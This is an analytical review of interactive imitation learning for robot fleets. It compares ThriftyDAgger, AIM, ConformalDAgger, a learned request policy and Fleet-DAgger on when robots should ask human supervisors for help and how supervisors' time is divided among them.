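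The user study is better evidence for ThriftyDAgger's rules than the training runs, where extra human data could have explained its lead. ThriftyDAgger's interventions were about as long as LazyDAgger's, at 23 and 22 actions, and it used fewer of them. The most likely explanation is that help came at more useful moments or ended at better ones. The study may understate how well SafeDAgger can perform, because its threshold was a value that Zhang and Cho had recommended for their driving task. A threshold tuned to pegs and rings might have produced fewer requests.

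The HG-DAgger result is more surprising. With HG-DAgger, volunteers gave the robots their full attention for an average of 13 minutes and got 5.1 successes. With ThriftyDAgger, they got 9.2 successes in 10.5 minutes and also played cards. Hoque and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of following three robots at once, which volunteers found cumbersome. Under HG-DAgger, a robot in trouble keeps following its failing policy until someone notices, which makes the lost time hard to see.

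But divided attention may explain only part of HG-DAgger's shortfall. In the single-robot tests, where HG-DAgger did well, the supervisor was an expert on the task. Most people who have just learned to steer a simulated arm will not recognize the start of a bad grasp. Testing the same volunteers with a single robot would have shown how much of the shortfall came from inexperience.

### How long the robots waited

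The published idle times are averages per robot, so the fleet's total is three times as large. For the robot-gated methods, human actions, robot actions and this total add up to 1,050, which is three robots times 350 steps. (The human and robot actions for HG-DAgger add up to 1,032, and the table does not account for the other 18.) Since a volunteer could take only one action per timestep, the number of human actions also gives the number of steps on which they were busy with robots. From these figures it is possible to work out several things that the paper does not report:

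| Method | Share of steps the volunteer was busy | Human actions per intervention | Idle steps, all robots | Idle steps per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 51% | 22.7 | 77.4 | 9.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 63% | 22.0 | 111.3 | 11.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 67% | 10.6 | 115.2 | 5.2 |

SafeDAgger's robots waited about half as long per request as the others, because the intervention ahead of them in the queue ended sooner. But they asked for help more than twice as often as LazyDAgger's, so they lost slightly more time in total. With all three methods, the average wait was roughly half the length of an intervention.

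Individual waits also varied widely around the average of 9.8 steps. A robot that asked while the volunteer was playing cards did not wait, and one that asked just after another robot waited for nearly the whole time the volunteer spent helping the other. If the volunteer was busy for half of ThriftyDAgger's requests, the robots making those requests waited about 20 steps on average, or roughly 40 seconds.

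LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger left the robots idle for almost the same total time, even though one method interrupted people 10 times and the other 22 times. This was possible only because the simulator paused for the human, as it had in the single-robot tests, so switching took no timesteps. A volunteer could finish turning over a card, change screens and puzzle over a tilted ring for ten seconds without any simulated time passing. The idle figures therefore measure only the time robots spent queued behind other robots.

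### What the interruptions did to the volunteers

Volunteers found more card pairs with ThriftyDAgger mostly because they had more time to play. Hoque and colleagues timed how long volunteers spent steering robots, and subtracting that from the session length leaves about 260 seconds of free time with ThriftyDAgger, 194 with LazyDAgger and 165 with SafeDAgger. Volunteers found a pair every 7.9 seconds of that free time with ThriftyDAgger and every 9.3 seconds with either of the others. Compared with LazyDAgger, they had 34% more free time with ThriftyDAgger and played about 18% faster.

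People played at the same rate with SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, but they should have been slower with SafeDAgger if interruptions had badly hurt their play. Similarly, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* that a robot's interruptions only slightly reduced people's performance on a secondary task, though people thought the interrupting robot much less helpful. In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023) had 39 people watch four or nine robots for faults, and sometimes interrupted them with a second task. Interruptions did not measurably change how many faults people reported or how quickly, but they made the work feel harder, especially when the second task had nothing to do with robots.

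The ThriftyDAgger volunteers' ratings fit this pattern. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated mental demand and frustration at similar levels for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger, and clearly higher for SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger. They complained that SafeDAgger's robots kept asking for help in nearly the same situation. They gave all these ratings after trying all four methods, so the scores depend partly on memory. Still, a volunteer can tolerate ten minutes of annoying requests more easily than an operator can tolerate a whole shift of them.

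A more recent experiment with a real robot also suggests that fewer requests, made at better times, are easier on people. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while they checked the labels on objects it had detected. A learned request rule produced 10.7 alerts in ten minutes, compared with 17.0 for a rule with fixed thresholds. With the learned rule, the robot covered more ground (678 square metres against 596) and people rated their workload lower. They rated it highest when there were no alerts and they had to notice problems themselves.

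### The waits that the study leaves out

Hoque and colleagues told their volunteers to answer every chime at once, but people with work of their own often don't. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018) reports how long people took to respond when a robot interrupted them. The median was 12.4 seconds when a hidden experimenter chose the moment, 21.0 seconds when a computer model chose it, and 48.2 seconds when it was chosen at random. ThriftyDAgger's requests depend on the robot's situation, not on what the person is doing, so the longer delays are probably more realistic for it.

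Even the shortest delay, 12.4 seconds, would change the results considerably. At two seconds a step, it is about six steps. If every request had added six steps of waiting, the fleet's idle time would have risen from 77 steps to about 125 with ThriftyDAgger, from 111 to 171 with LazyDAgger, and from 115 to 248 with SafeDAgger, which is almost a quarter of its robots' total time. This is a rough estimate, because a volunteer already at the controls would respond to the next robot faster, while a robot that joined the queue during the delay would wait longer. But it suggests that the study understates the advantage of asking rarely.

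People may also ignore a request. Jiang and colleagues let participants decide whether to respond to each alert, and even with the learned rule, 37% of alerts did not lead to an intervention that got the robot exploring again. A robot in a fleet needs a plan for unanswered requests, but the instructions given to volunteers in the ThriftyDAgger study prevented this situation from arising.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, divide the time a vehicle waits for its operator into three parts: time in a queue, time while the operator works out what to do, and time before the operator realises that the vehicle needs attention. When they added these waits to a simulation of drones, the number that one operator could control fell by up to 67%, and the largest cause was operators failing to notice a problem. The ThriftyDAgger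 study measures only the time in the queue. Pausing the simulator removed the thinking time, and the chime removed most of the unnoticed problems, or at least those that the robot detected.

Waiting also did no harm in the study. The simulated rings stayed where they were, and an attempt ended after a set number of actions, so a robot could probably wait without reducing its chance of success. The three robots also worked separately, so one that stopped could not block another. In a warehouse, by contrast, an arm that stops beside a moving conveyor misses parcels, and a cart that stops in an aisle holds up the carts behind it. Cummings and Mitchell note that waiting can be extremely hazardous for underwater vehicles that have to surface to communicate. They add that most vehicles can follow a preset plan if nobody responds, but that the mission is likely to suffer if waits grow unexpectedly.

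The fleet was also too small to show how waits grow with fleet size. With three robots, at most two can be waiting, and a waiting robot makes no new requests. Each robot running ThriftyDAgger took up about 17% of the volunteer's steps, so the limit is again five robots per person.

Hoque's later work on larger fleets does not fill all of these gaps. One limitation he lists is that the people in his model always know every robot's situation and can switch between robots without delay.

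## Three later rules for when to ask

Three robots running ThriftyDAgger took up half of each volunteer's time, so a larger fleet needs more supervisors or robots that choose better when to ask. ThriftyDAgger's robots ask when a state is novel or risky. Later researchers have tried other rules for when to ask.

### AIM: asking when the expert would act differently

Cai and colleagues begin by criticising the use of novelty to decide when to ask. For two drives in the MetaDrive simulator, they plotted the variance among several copies of a driving policy and when a human stepped in. In one drive, the car in front suddenly turned right and the human judged that an intervention was needed, but the variance stayed below the threshold for asking. In the other, a more practised policy was handling a curve well, but the variance rose above the threshold.

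Two drives can illustrate the problem, but they are too few to show how common it is. The criticism also applies only to ThriftyDAgger's novelty test, because its risk test is meant to catch states that are familiar but dangerous.

Their alternative, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism or AIM, trains a network Q(s, a) to estimate how likely the expert would be to step in if the robot took action a in state s. The labels come from states in which the expert has already acted. The expert's own action gets the label −1. The action that the robot's current policy would take there gets +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a tolerance ε, and no label otherwise. Training reduces

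E[ (Q(s, a_h) + 1)² ] + E[ f · (Q(s, a_r) − 1)² ]

where a_h is the expert's action, a_r is the robot's, and f is 1 if ‖a_r − a_h‖² > ε and 0 if not. If five copies of a policy have all learned the same bad habit, they agree with one another and their variance is low, but the label is still +1. As the robot learns to match the expert, the +1 labels disappear and the estimates sink towards −1.

AIM thus goes back to SafeDAgger's action gap and inherits its weakness in tight spots. What it adds is a way to look ahead. A second loss term, known as a temporal-difference term, reduces

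[ Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′) ]²

over the steps of both robot and expert, where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over possible next actions a′, and γ is 0.99. This term pulls the value of each state towards the value of the next, so a likely disagreement also raises the values of the states leading up to it. If the value ten steps ahead is 1, this term alone would give the present state a value of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and the robot can ask before the trouble arrives. ThriftyDAgger's risk network looks ahead in much the same way, though it predicts whether the task will succeed, not whether the expert would disagree.

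The robot asks when Q(s, a_r) exceeds the 95th percentile of the values for states it has visited on its own. The expert then keeps control until the action gap is at most ε. The computer sets ε to the average gap after two warm-up attempts that the expert watches throughout.

A percentile is an odd threshold for a method meant to reduce requests automatically because, as with ThriftyDAgger, a fixed share of the stored states always lies above it. Requests can still become rarer if most of those states date from early training and the robot no longer reaches them. Needless requests also end quickly, because control returns to the robot after a single action if robot and expert agree, but a person would still have had to drop other work for that action. Cai and colleagues count the expert's steps, not the separate interventions, so we can't tell from their figures whether AIM would interrupt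 a person less often.

They tested AIM on MetaDrive, with 50 road maps for training and 50 others for testing, and on MiniGrid, a grid world where the robot must find its way through several rooms and open the doors between them. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. The success rates are averages over five training runs, using the best version of the policy from each. PVP is another human-gated method.

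| Method | MetaDrive success | Expert's share of steps | MiniGrid success | Expert's share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.82 | 24% | 0.63 | 9% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.58 | 21% | 0.42 | 27% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.60 | 55% | 0.38 | 36% |
| HG-DAgger | 0.61 | 45% | 0.20 | 12% |
| PVP | 0.62 | 19% | 0.34 | 12% |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.33 | 100% | 0.01 | 100% |

The expert succeeded at rates of 0.84 and 0.78, so AIM's driver nearly matched it. Extra data cannot explain AIM's lead over ThriftyDAgger in MetaDrive, since AIM used about 1,900 expert actions and ThriftyDAgger used 2,000. However, Cai and colleagues gave all the robot-gated methods the same threshold for handing back control, so ThriftyDAgger seems to have run without its separate risk test for doing so. That test may have been its most useful part.

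The comparison with the human-gated methods is less even because time spent watching counts towards their 2,000 steps. HG-DAgger's policy therefore learned from only about 900 expert actions, and PVP's from about 400. This is a reasonable way to account for the expert's attention, but it does not show that AIM chooses better moments for help than a watching expert does. To test this, Cai and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on equal amounts of the expert data that each method had collected. AIM's data was about as useful as PVP's, which suggests that AIM chooses moments about as well as a watching expert.

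AIM did not reduce the expert's share of the driving, which was 24%, compared with 21% under ThriftyDAgger. Under either rule, fewer than five cars in training would fill one supervisor's time. But AIM trained a better driver with about the same amount of help. In MiniGrid it also needed much less help, so one supervisor could in principle serve eleven robots instead of three.

Removing the temporal-difference term from AIM lowered its success rate in MetaDrive from 0.82 to 0.57, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's. A version that put the labels on rewards instead of on Q reached 0.61. AIM's forecasts beat ThriftyDAgger's, possibly because ThriftyDAgger's risk network has to learn from completed drives, which are rare early in training, while AIM gets labels from every state in which the expert acts. The experiments do not test this explanation.

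The "human" in these experiments was a neural network trained for 20 million steps. During the warm-up, it stepped in whenever the action gap exceeded the tolerance, so AIM learned to predict an expert that follows the rule AIM assumes. Real supervisors follow such a rule less consistently. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no tests with people, and they did not study the supervision of several robots at once.

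### ConformalDAgger: a margin that the expert's answers adjust

A network's estimate of novelty or disagreement can be badly wrong after something changes, such as how the expert wants the job done. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, propose correcting the robot's uncertainty while it works. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts a margin around every action the robot proposes. Whenever the expert acts, the computer checks whether that action fell inside the margin, and widens the margin if it didn't. The robot asks for help when its margin is wide.

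The technique comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that put ranges around predictions so that the ranges contain the truth at a chosen rate. Suppose the margin q should miss on a share α of steps. If the expert's action were known at every step, the update would be

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + γ (errₜ − α)

where errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.01, a miss widens the margin by 0.009 and a hit narrows it by 0.001. The margin holds steady only when one action in ten falls outside it.

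Most of the time, though, a robot working alone does not learn what the expert would have done. Zhao and colleagues therefore use

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γ / pₜ) (errₜ − α) · obsₜ

where obsₜ is 1 if the expert acts at that step and 0 if not, and pₜ is the chance of that happening. Without an answer, the margin stays as it is. If the expert acts on one step in five, each answer moves the margin five times as far, which on average makes up for the missing ones.

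Dividing by the chance of an answer differs from choosing a larger γ only when that chance varies, as it would with a busy supervisor. Zhao and colleagues' tests on Amazon's share price show what happens when the chance is constant. The true price was available a tenth of the time, and the predicted range was meant to contain it on 90% of days. At three learning rates, each ten times the last, the undivided update covered 69.0%, 87.6% and 90.3% of days. The divided update, whose steps were ten times larger, covered 87.6%, 90.3% and 93.7%. The ranges that covered 93.7% averaged 425 wide, nine times the width of those that covered 90.3%.

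For a fixed γ, the gap between the actual share of misses and α over T steps is at most

(B/γ + 1/p_min) / T

where B is the largest possible error and p_min is the smallest chance of an answer at any step. The gap shrinks towards zero over time, however the data change. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, describe this as a guarantee about the average over the chance arrival of answers, so a single run can do worse.

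The guarantee also takes many steps to become tight. With B at 0.3, γ at 0.01 and p_min at 0.2, the bound is 35/T, so the miss rate can still be off target by 35 percentage points after 100 steps and by one point after 3,500. The simulated attempts in Zhao and colleagues' robot tests lasted at most 100 steps, and the margin returned to its starting value after every two attempts. They acknowledge that real deployments are finite, and they rely on their experiments to show that the method is useful. Even a miss rate exactly on target would not limit the robot's failures or its requests, because it only describes how often the expert's action falls inside the margin.

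### What the conformal rule catches

A robot running ConformalDAgger asks when the width of its margin exceeds a threshold. That width depends on past answers, not the present state, so at any given moment it is the same whether the robot is beside a cliff or in an empty field. Because the robot asks only after the expert has recently acted outside its margins, it also needs some answers it did not ask for. Otherwise, a narrow margin would never widen. In the main tests, the expert intervened unasked on a random 20% of steps. At that rate, unrequested interventions for five robots would take up all of a supervisor's time.

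Zhao and colleagues simulated a robot that carries a cup to a target, and had the expert switch to a different target in the fifth practice episode. With ConformalDAgger, the share of steps on which the expert acted jumped from about 20% to about 60%, while with EnsembleDAgger it stayed near 30%. ConformalDAgger's margin missed at most 40% of the time after the switch and about 20% later, while EnsembleDAgger's equivalent range missed every time at first and about 40% later. The robot also learned the new target faster with ConformalDAgger, and needed fewer interventions than with LazyDAgger. When the expert's behavior stayed the same, or when only the robot's starting position changed, ConformalDAgger did about as well as the other methods.

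They then tested the methods on a real arm that wiped a marker line off a whiteboard with a sponge. The arm had learned from 50 demonstrations of straight strokes, and the expert then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger's requests rose clearly after the switch, while EnsembleDAgger's and SafeDAgger's rose only slightly. After retraining, the ConformalDAgger arm made the more distinct zigzag, though this is a judgement by eye.

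These results support the claim that the rule detects a change in what the expert wants, but they give less evidence of how well it uses a supervisor's time. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold by hand so that the robot would ask a few questions in the first episode. At half that threshold, the robot asked on 70–80% of steps even before anything had changed.

### When the chance of an answer depends on other robots

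Zhao and colleagues assume that a person always answers a robot's request. Their proof also assumes that, given what the robot currently senses, the chance of getting an answer doesn't depend on whether the margin has missed. Both assumptions are reasonable for one robot and one attentive expert.

Robots in a fleet can still get an answer to every request if they stop and wait, though this leaves them idle. The sponge-wiping arm did this when it paused and put an alert on a screen. A busier supervisor would still make fewer corrections that the robot hadn't asked for, so the robot would need an up-to-date estimate of how likely those corrections are.

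The problem is more serious if robots carry on when nobody answers. Suppose heavy rain makes a whole fleet err at once and fills the queue. One robot makes 100 requests in dry weather and 100 in the rain, and the supervisor answers all of the first group but only 25 of the second. The robot's margin misses on 5% of the dry steps and 30% of the rainy ones. The 125 answers then contain 5 + 7.5 = 12.5 misses, or 10%, which is exactly the target. A robot that assumes every request gets an answer therefore won't adjust its margin, even though the true miss rate across all 200 requests is 17.5%.

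The formula can correct this because pₜ can change from step to step. If the robot used its actual chance of getting an answer in the rain, one in four, each answer in the rain would count four times, the estimated miss rate would be 17.5%, and the margin would widen. The computer running the fleet could estimate that chance from the number of robots waiting or the share of recent requests that got answers.

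However, a correct average chance of getting an answer is not enough if the supervisor picks requests by how hard they look, or if an allocation policy sends the most urgent ones first. The chance of an answer then depends on the error itself, so the answered requests no longer represent the rest. The same condition applies to late answers in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which monitors systems that retrieve documents for language models. Its guarantee holds only if the delays are unrelated to the outcomes.

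Overload causes a different problem. Hou, Park and colleagues (2025) use the same update to check approximate calculations in *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading*. They point out that the bound requires the chance of an answer to stay above some positive floor. As that chance falls, each answer also moves the margin further. With γ at 0.01 and one request in fifty answered, a miss widens the margin by 0.45, which takes nine hits to undo. The sponge-wiping arm asked for help whenever its margin was wider than 0.07. A fleet of such robots could respond to a long queue by making more requests, which would lengthen the queue. Zhao and colleagues tested only one robot at a time, so this remains a prediction.

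Two later papers suggest partial remedies. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that must either act or ask at each step and never finds out whether its own actions were right. The learner asks at random, and less often in longer runs, with questions on about 10% of steps in a run of 1,000 and 1% in a run of a million. Random questions give a fair sample of all situations, and Skalse and colleagues prove that cleverer timing cannot improve the worst-case guarantee. A fleet could reserve some of the supervisor's time for random checks, but the supervisor would have to answer them even when the queue is long.

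*Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) comes closer to the situation of a busy supervisor. In its setting, feedback arrives late, and the system loses some of it because it can keep only a limited number of cases open. The method chooses which cases to keep open, and for how long, while it sets its ranges. In a fleet, several robots would compete to keep their cases open.

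### Asking only when help would work

Unlike these rules, the request policy of Jiang and colleagues takes into account whether the supervisor can do anything about the problem. It is for robots that explore unfamiliar ground. A person helps such a robot by placing a waypoint on a map for it to drive to.

The policy is a neural network that takes in the robot's recent movements, the area it has explored, the time since its last alert and a map of nearby obstacles. Two parts of the network predict the robot's progress on a scale from 0 to 1. One predicts progress without help and learns from stretches when nobody was helping. The other predicts progress after an intervention and learns from the results of past ones. Learning these predictions forces the network to represent what matters for the decision, but they don't directly determine whether the robot asks. A third part then estimates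 the long-term reward of asking and of not asking.

At each step the robot earns +1 if it has explored new ground and −1 if it has not. For an alert, the reward depends on what follows:

- If a person helps and the robot makes progress, the reward is 1 + 10/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the newly explored area.
- If a person helps and the robot makes no progress, it is −1.
- If nobody helps and the robot makes progress anyway, it is −1, because the alert was unnecessary.
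- If nobody helps and the robot stays stuck, it is +1, because the alert was justified.

The reward for successful help starts at 6 for the slightest progress and levels off near 11 once Δ reaches about 5, so it depends far more on whether help works than on how well it works. The reward includes no separate penalty for using the supervisor's time. If a person answers an alert and the robot then makes progress, the robot receives at least 6, even if it could have managed alone.

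The last case in the list matters most for a fleet. A stuck robot does better by asking than by staying silent, even if nobody comes, so it has no reason to stop asking a busy supervisor. The household robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), by contrast, asks less when it estimates that a person is unlikely to help. After a person turned down two requests in a row, its estimate of the chance that they would help next time fell to 5%. Asking less is considerate towards someone who does not want to help, but a robot that mistook a long queue for unwillingness would stop asking just when many robots were in trouble.

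Jiang and colleagues trained the policy on 134 recorded exploration runs in simulation. They tested it on new maps with simulated helpers modelled on the recorded interventions of 27 people, some expert and some novice. The table gives averages over 50 runs with each kind of helper.

| Request rule | Area, expert helper (m²) | Recovery time (s) | Area per alert (m²) | Area, novice helper (m²) | Recovery time (s) | Area per alert (m²) |
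|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full learned policy | 232.0 | 29.1 | 21.1 | 217.0 | 41.2 | 16.7 |
| Learned policy without the two predictors | 220.2 | 40.4 | 17.4 | 198.6 | 45.7 | 14.8 |
| LinUCB | 224.3 | 38.7 | 16.8 | 205.8 | 56.7 | 13.2 |
| Predictors with fixed cut-offs | 218.6 | 43.8 | 14.6 | 205.4 | 63.5 | 10.8 |
| Fixed thresholds on movement and progress | 199.0 | 70.5 | 8.3 | 189.7 | 100.6 | 4.7 |

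The fixed-threshold rule sends an alert if the robot has barely moved for 12 seconds or has found no new ground for 10. With expert helpers, it sent roughly 24 alerts per run, compared with about 11 for the full policy. LinUCB, a simpler learning method, picks whichever choice has the better expected immediate reward, without planning ahead. It came within about 3% of the full policy's explored area with expert helpers and 5% with novices, so most of the extra area came from taking the situation into account at all. The more elaborate network mainly reduced alerts and recovery time. With expert helpers, nearly all of that reduction depended on the two predictors, but with novices the network clearly beat LinUCB on both measures even without them. When the network lacked the predictors, it explored slightly less than LinUCB with either kind of helper.

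A robot may free itself after an alert, so its progress does not prove that the help worked. Jiang and colleagues therefore replayed 40 situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with the intervention (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0).

In the outdoor study, the four-legged robot explored 73 square metres per alert with the learned policy and 50 with fixed thresholds. The learned policy also raised the share of alerts that led to a successful intervention from 47% to 63%. Average workload ratings were 39 out of 100 with the learned policy, 44 with fixed thresholds and 52 with no alerts. Recovery was three seconds faster with the learned policy, but that difference could be due to chance, and people trusted the robot about equally in all three conditions. The predictors had learned only from simulation, but their typical error outdoors was about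 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. The outdoor study did not include LinUCB, so it shows that a learned rule can beat fixed thresholds in the field, but not that the rule has to be this complicated.

The simulated helpers responded to every alert immediately. A policy tuned to instant help may overestimate the value of asking when the request will wait ten minutes in a queue, unless it takes the queue's length as an input.

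### The same trouble under different rules

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a locked gate. Under ThriftyDAgger, the estimated risk should rise and the robot would ask. Under AIM, it would ask only if the expert would do something different, such as turn round and take another street. Under ConformalDAgger, whether it asks would depend on earlier answers, not on the gate itself. Under Jiang and colleagues' policy, it would ask if interventions at similar obstacles had got it moving before.

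If a van cuts in at a junction the robot has crossed a hundred times, AIM has the advantage because it can learn to expect a disagreement a few steps ahead, whereas a rule based on progress may respond too late. Li and colleagues accept this limitation in their own rule, which uses a general-purpose vision model to score how far along a task is. The robot asks if the score falls sharply over the last 75 readings or fails to rise over the last 225. In simulation, the rule separated failing attempts from successful ones very well, and it needs no retraining as the robot learns. But a robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before it asks, which is tolerable when stacking blocks but too slow when a van cuts in.

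If the customer now wants parcels at the back door, the robot may be heading to the wrong place even though it is on a familiar street, at low risk and making steady progress. ConformalDAgger suits this case best, as long as somebody corrects the robot without being asked.

Jiang and colleagues' policy is the only one of these that estimates what the supervisor could achieve. That matters more as supervisors get busier, since a request that nobody can resolve holds up every robot behind it in the queue. But the policy judges each request as if no other robot were waiting. Jiang and colleagues leave the problem of robots competing for a supervisor's attention to future work.

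## Fleet-DAgger: ten supervisors for a hundred robots

In *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), an older paper from the group behind ThriftyDAgger, Hoque, Chen and colleagues take up the competition between robots. They study what they call interactive fleet learning, in which many robots share a few supervisors and every robot learns from the help any one of them gets. Companies were already running fleets roughly this way. In Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), Hoque mentions Waymo's "fleet response" and Zoox's "TeleGuidance", and writes that companies had to improvise their rules for when a robot should give up control.

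### Teaching robots or picking them up

The model has N robots and M supervisors, with N much larger than M. The robots do the same task in separate workspaces and use the same policy. At every timestep, an allocation policy determines which supervisor, if any, helps each robot. It can use the state of every robot, the robots' current policy and how long each intervention has lasted. Scaled Autonomy had already divided one operator's attention among learning robots, and index-based methods had assigned several operators to robots that do not learn. Hoque and colleagues believe they were the first to formalise the case with several supervisors and learning robots.

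A supervisor can take the controls of a working robot, which adds a training example at every timestep and improves the whole fleet's policy. If a robot has fallen over, broken something or got stuck, the supervisor has to perform a hard reset instead. This takes t_R timesteps and returns the robot to a starting position so it can work again, but adds no training data. The allocation policy has to divide the supervisors' time between these two tasks.

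To compare allocation policies, Hoque and colleagues use the return on human effort, or ROHE. In Hoque's dissertation the formula is

ROHE = E[ (M/N) · Σr / (1 + Σh) ]

where Σr is the reward that all the robots earn over the whole run, and Σh is the human time, found by adding up the number of supervisors at work in each timestep. E stands for the average over possible runs, and the 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps. The factor M/N turns the fraction into reward per robot divided by working time per supervisor. An earlier version of the formula leaves out M/N and the 1, which makes little difference when comparing algorithms on the same fleet.

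Suppose 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 600 tasks, for a reward of 1 each, and the supervisors spend 20,000 timesteps helping. Hoque and colleagues count human time in hundreds of timesteps in their simulations, so Σh is 200. Ignoring the 1 in the denominator, the ROHE is 0.1 × 600 / 200, or 0.3. If another fleet of the same size completes 100 tasks but uses 1,000 timesteps of help, its ROHE is 0.1 × 100 / 10, or 1.0.

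The less productive fleet scores over three times as high. That makes sense if supervisors have other useful work between requests, but a company that pays them by the shift would rather have the 600 tasks. An accident lowers ROHE only through lost reward and the time needed to reset the robot. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that a fleet in a safety-critical setting might aim to minimise accidents instead.

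### Score, sort, stay, reassign

Fleet-DAgger is a family of algorithms that differ only in how they score a robot's need for help. At each timestep, all of them do the following:

1. Give every robot a priority score based on its state and the current policy. A score of zero means that the robot gets no help, even if a supervisor is free.
2. Keep supervisors where they are if they are in the middle of a hard reset, or have been at a robot's controls for less than a minimum time t_T.
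3. Sort the other robots with positive scores from highest to lowest.
4. Assign the free supervisors to robots from the top of the list down.

The minimum time keeps supervisors from switching rapidly between robots. Once it ends, the robot is ranked against all the others again and keeps its supervisor only if it still ranks high enough. This ranking replaces the tests that LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger use to decide when to hand back control. Training makes a small update to the shared policy at every timestep, so a correction to one robot soon affects the other 99.

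Hoque and colleagues recommend a version called C.U.R., for constraint, uncertainty and risk. It ranks stuck robots first, then robots whose uncertainty exceeds a cut-off, then robots with a high estimated chance of getting stuck. It measures uncertainty by the variance among copies of the policy, which is how EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger measure novelty.

In an example with five walking robots and two supervisors, each intervention lasts at least five timesteps. One supervisor has been steering robot 1 for three timesteps and must stay for two more. Robot 2 has fallen over. Robots 3 and 4 have uncertainties of 0.09 and 0.06, above the cut-off of 0.05. Robot 5 is in a familiar situation but has an estimated 70% chance of falling. The free supervisor goes to robot 2 and spends five timesteps getting it upright. When the other supervisor becomes free, robot 3 is next in line.

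Until then, robots 3, 4 and 5 carry on alone. In the ThriftyDAgger user study, a robot that had asked for help stood still until someone came. With Fleet-DAgger, only a stuck robot stands still. An uncertain robot keeps following the policy it is uncertain about, and a robot at risk may well fall, as its risk estimate predicts. Some of these robots will manage without help, and others will fall and move to the top of the list. A shortage of supervisors therefore causes more hard resets, and the recorded idle time doesn't count robots that needed help but were still moving. Carrying on seems the wrong default for a robot that could safely stop and wait.

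At the start of training, C.U.R. reverses its first priority. It gives stuck robots a score of zero and leaves them where they are, while the supervisors steer the robots that still work. The reasoning is that a robot with a poor policy would soon get stuck again after a reset, so the time is better spent improving the policy. This period lasted 250 to 2,500 of the 10,000 timesteps, depending on the task. A robot that got stuck at timestep 100 of the longest period would have been idle for 2,400 timesteps, almost a quarter of the run. That is harmless in a simulator, but a delivery company could hardly leave stuck robots on the pavement while its staff taught the others.

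### Two meanings of risk

In ThriftyDAgger, risk is the chance that the robot will fail to complete its task, whereas in C.U.R. it is the chance that the robot will violate a constraint by entering a state that needs a hard reset. A robotic hand that grips a cube firmly but never moves it towards the target is at high risk under the first definition and low risk under the second.

C.U.R.'s definition better reflects the supervisor's workload, because briefly steering a robot before it falls can save a longer reset afterward. It also works for a robot that only has to keep walking, a task with no goal state for ThriftyDAgger's network to learn from. But it gives no priority to a robot that is safe but making no progress, so such a robot gets help only if its policy is uncertain.

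To train the risk network, Hoque and colleagues let a cloned policy run for about 20,000 timesteps on each of three simulated tasks, and gave the network a reward of 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise. Under the cloned policy, a two-legged body fell 376 times, a four-legged robot fell 63 times, and a robotic hand dropped its cube 47 times. These violations were rare, so Hoque and colleagues filled a quarter of each training batch with them. The network kept learning from new violations once the fleet was running.

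### A hundred simulated robots

The main experiments used the same three tasks, Humanoid, Anymal and AllegroHand, with 100 robots, ten supervisors and 10,000 timesteps. The supervisors were programs, each a fully trained policy for its task. A hard reset and the shortest intervention each took five timesteps. The robots started with a policy cloned from 5,000 recorded actions. Hoque and colleagues averaged the results over three runs.

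They compared C.U.R. with four alternatives:

- Behaviour cloning, in which supervisors only perform hard resets. To make up for the missing help, its policy learned from extra recordings, equal in amount to the human time that C.U.R. used.
- Random, which draws a new priority for every robot at every timestep. Its cut-off kept the expected human time equal to C.U.R.'s.
- Fleet-EnsembleDAgger, which ranks uncertain robots first and stuck ones after them.
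- Fleet-ThriftyDAgger, which combines uncertainty and the chance of task failure into one score and again puts stuck robots last. It ran only on AllegroHand, the one task with a goal state.

Fleet-ThriftyDAgger lacks the original's intervention budget and its test for handing back control, so its results say little about ThriftyDAgger itself.

On all three tasks, the fleet had more successes with C.U.R. than with any alternative at every point in training. C.U.R. also had the highest ROHE, and its ROHE rose over time, which means the policy was improving faster than total human time was growing. By the end, versions of C.U.R. without one or more of its parts, including one without the initial period, did worse on both measures.

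On AllegroHand, a version that ranked robots by uncertainty alone had a much higher ROHE early on. It was completing very few tasks at that stage, so Hoque and colleagues infer that it asked for hardly any help. The example of the two fleets shows the same weakness in the measure.

The paper's headline result is that C.U.R. achieves "up to 8.8× higher return on human effort" (ROHE) than the alternatives. This best-case figure must come from Humanoid or Anymal, simulated walking tasks with programs as supervisors, because the margin was smaller on AllegroHand and smaller still in a test with real arms. The comparison must be with Random or Fleet-EnsembleDAgger, because behaviour cloning has no ROHE.

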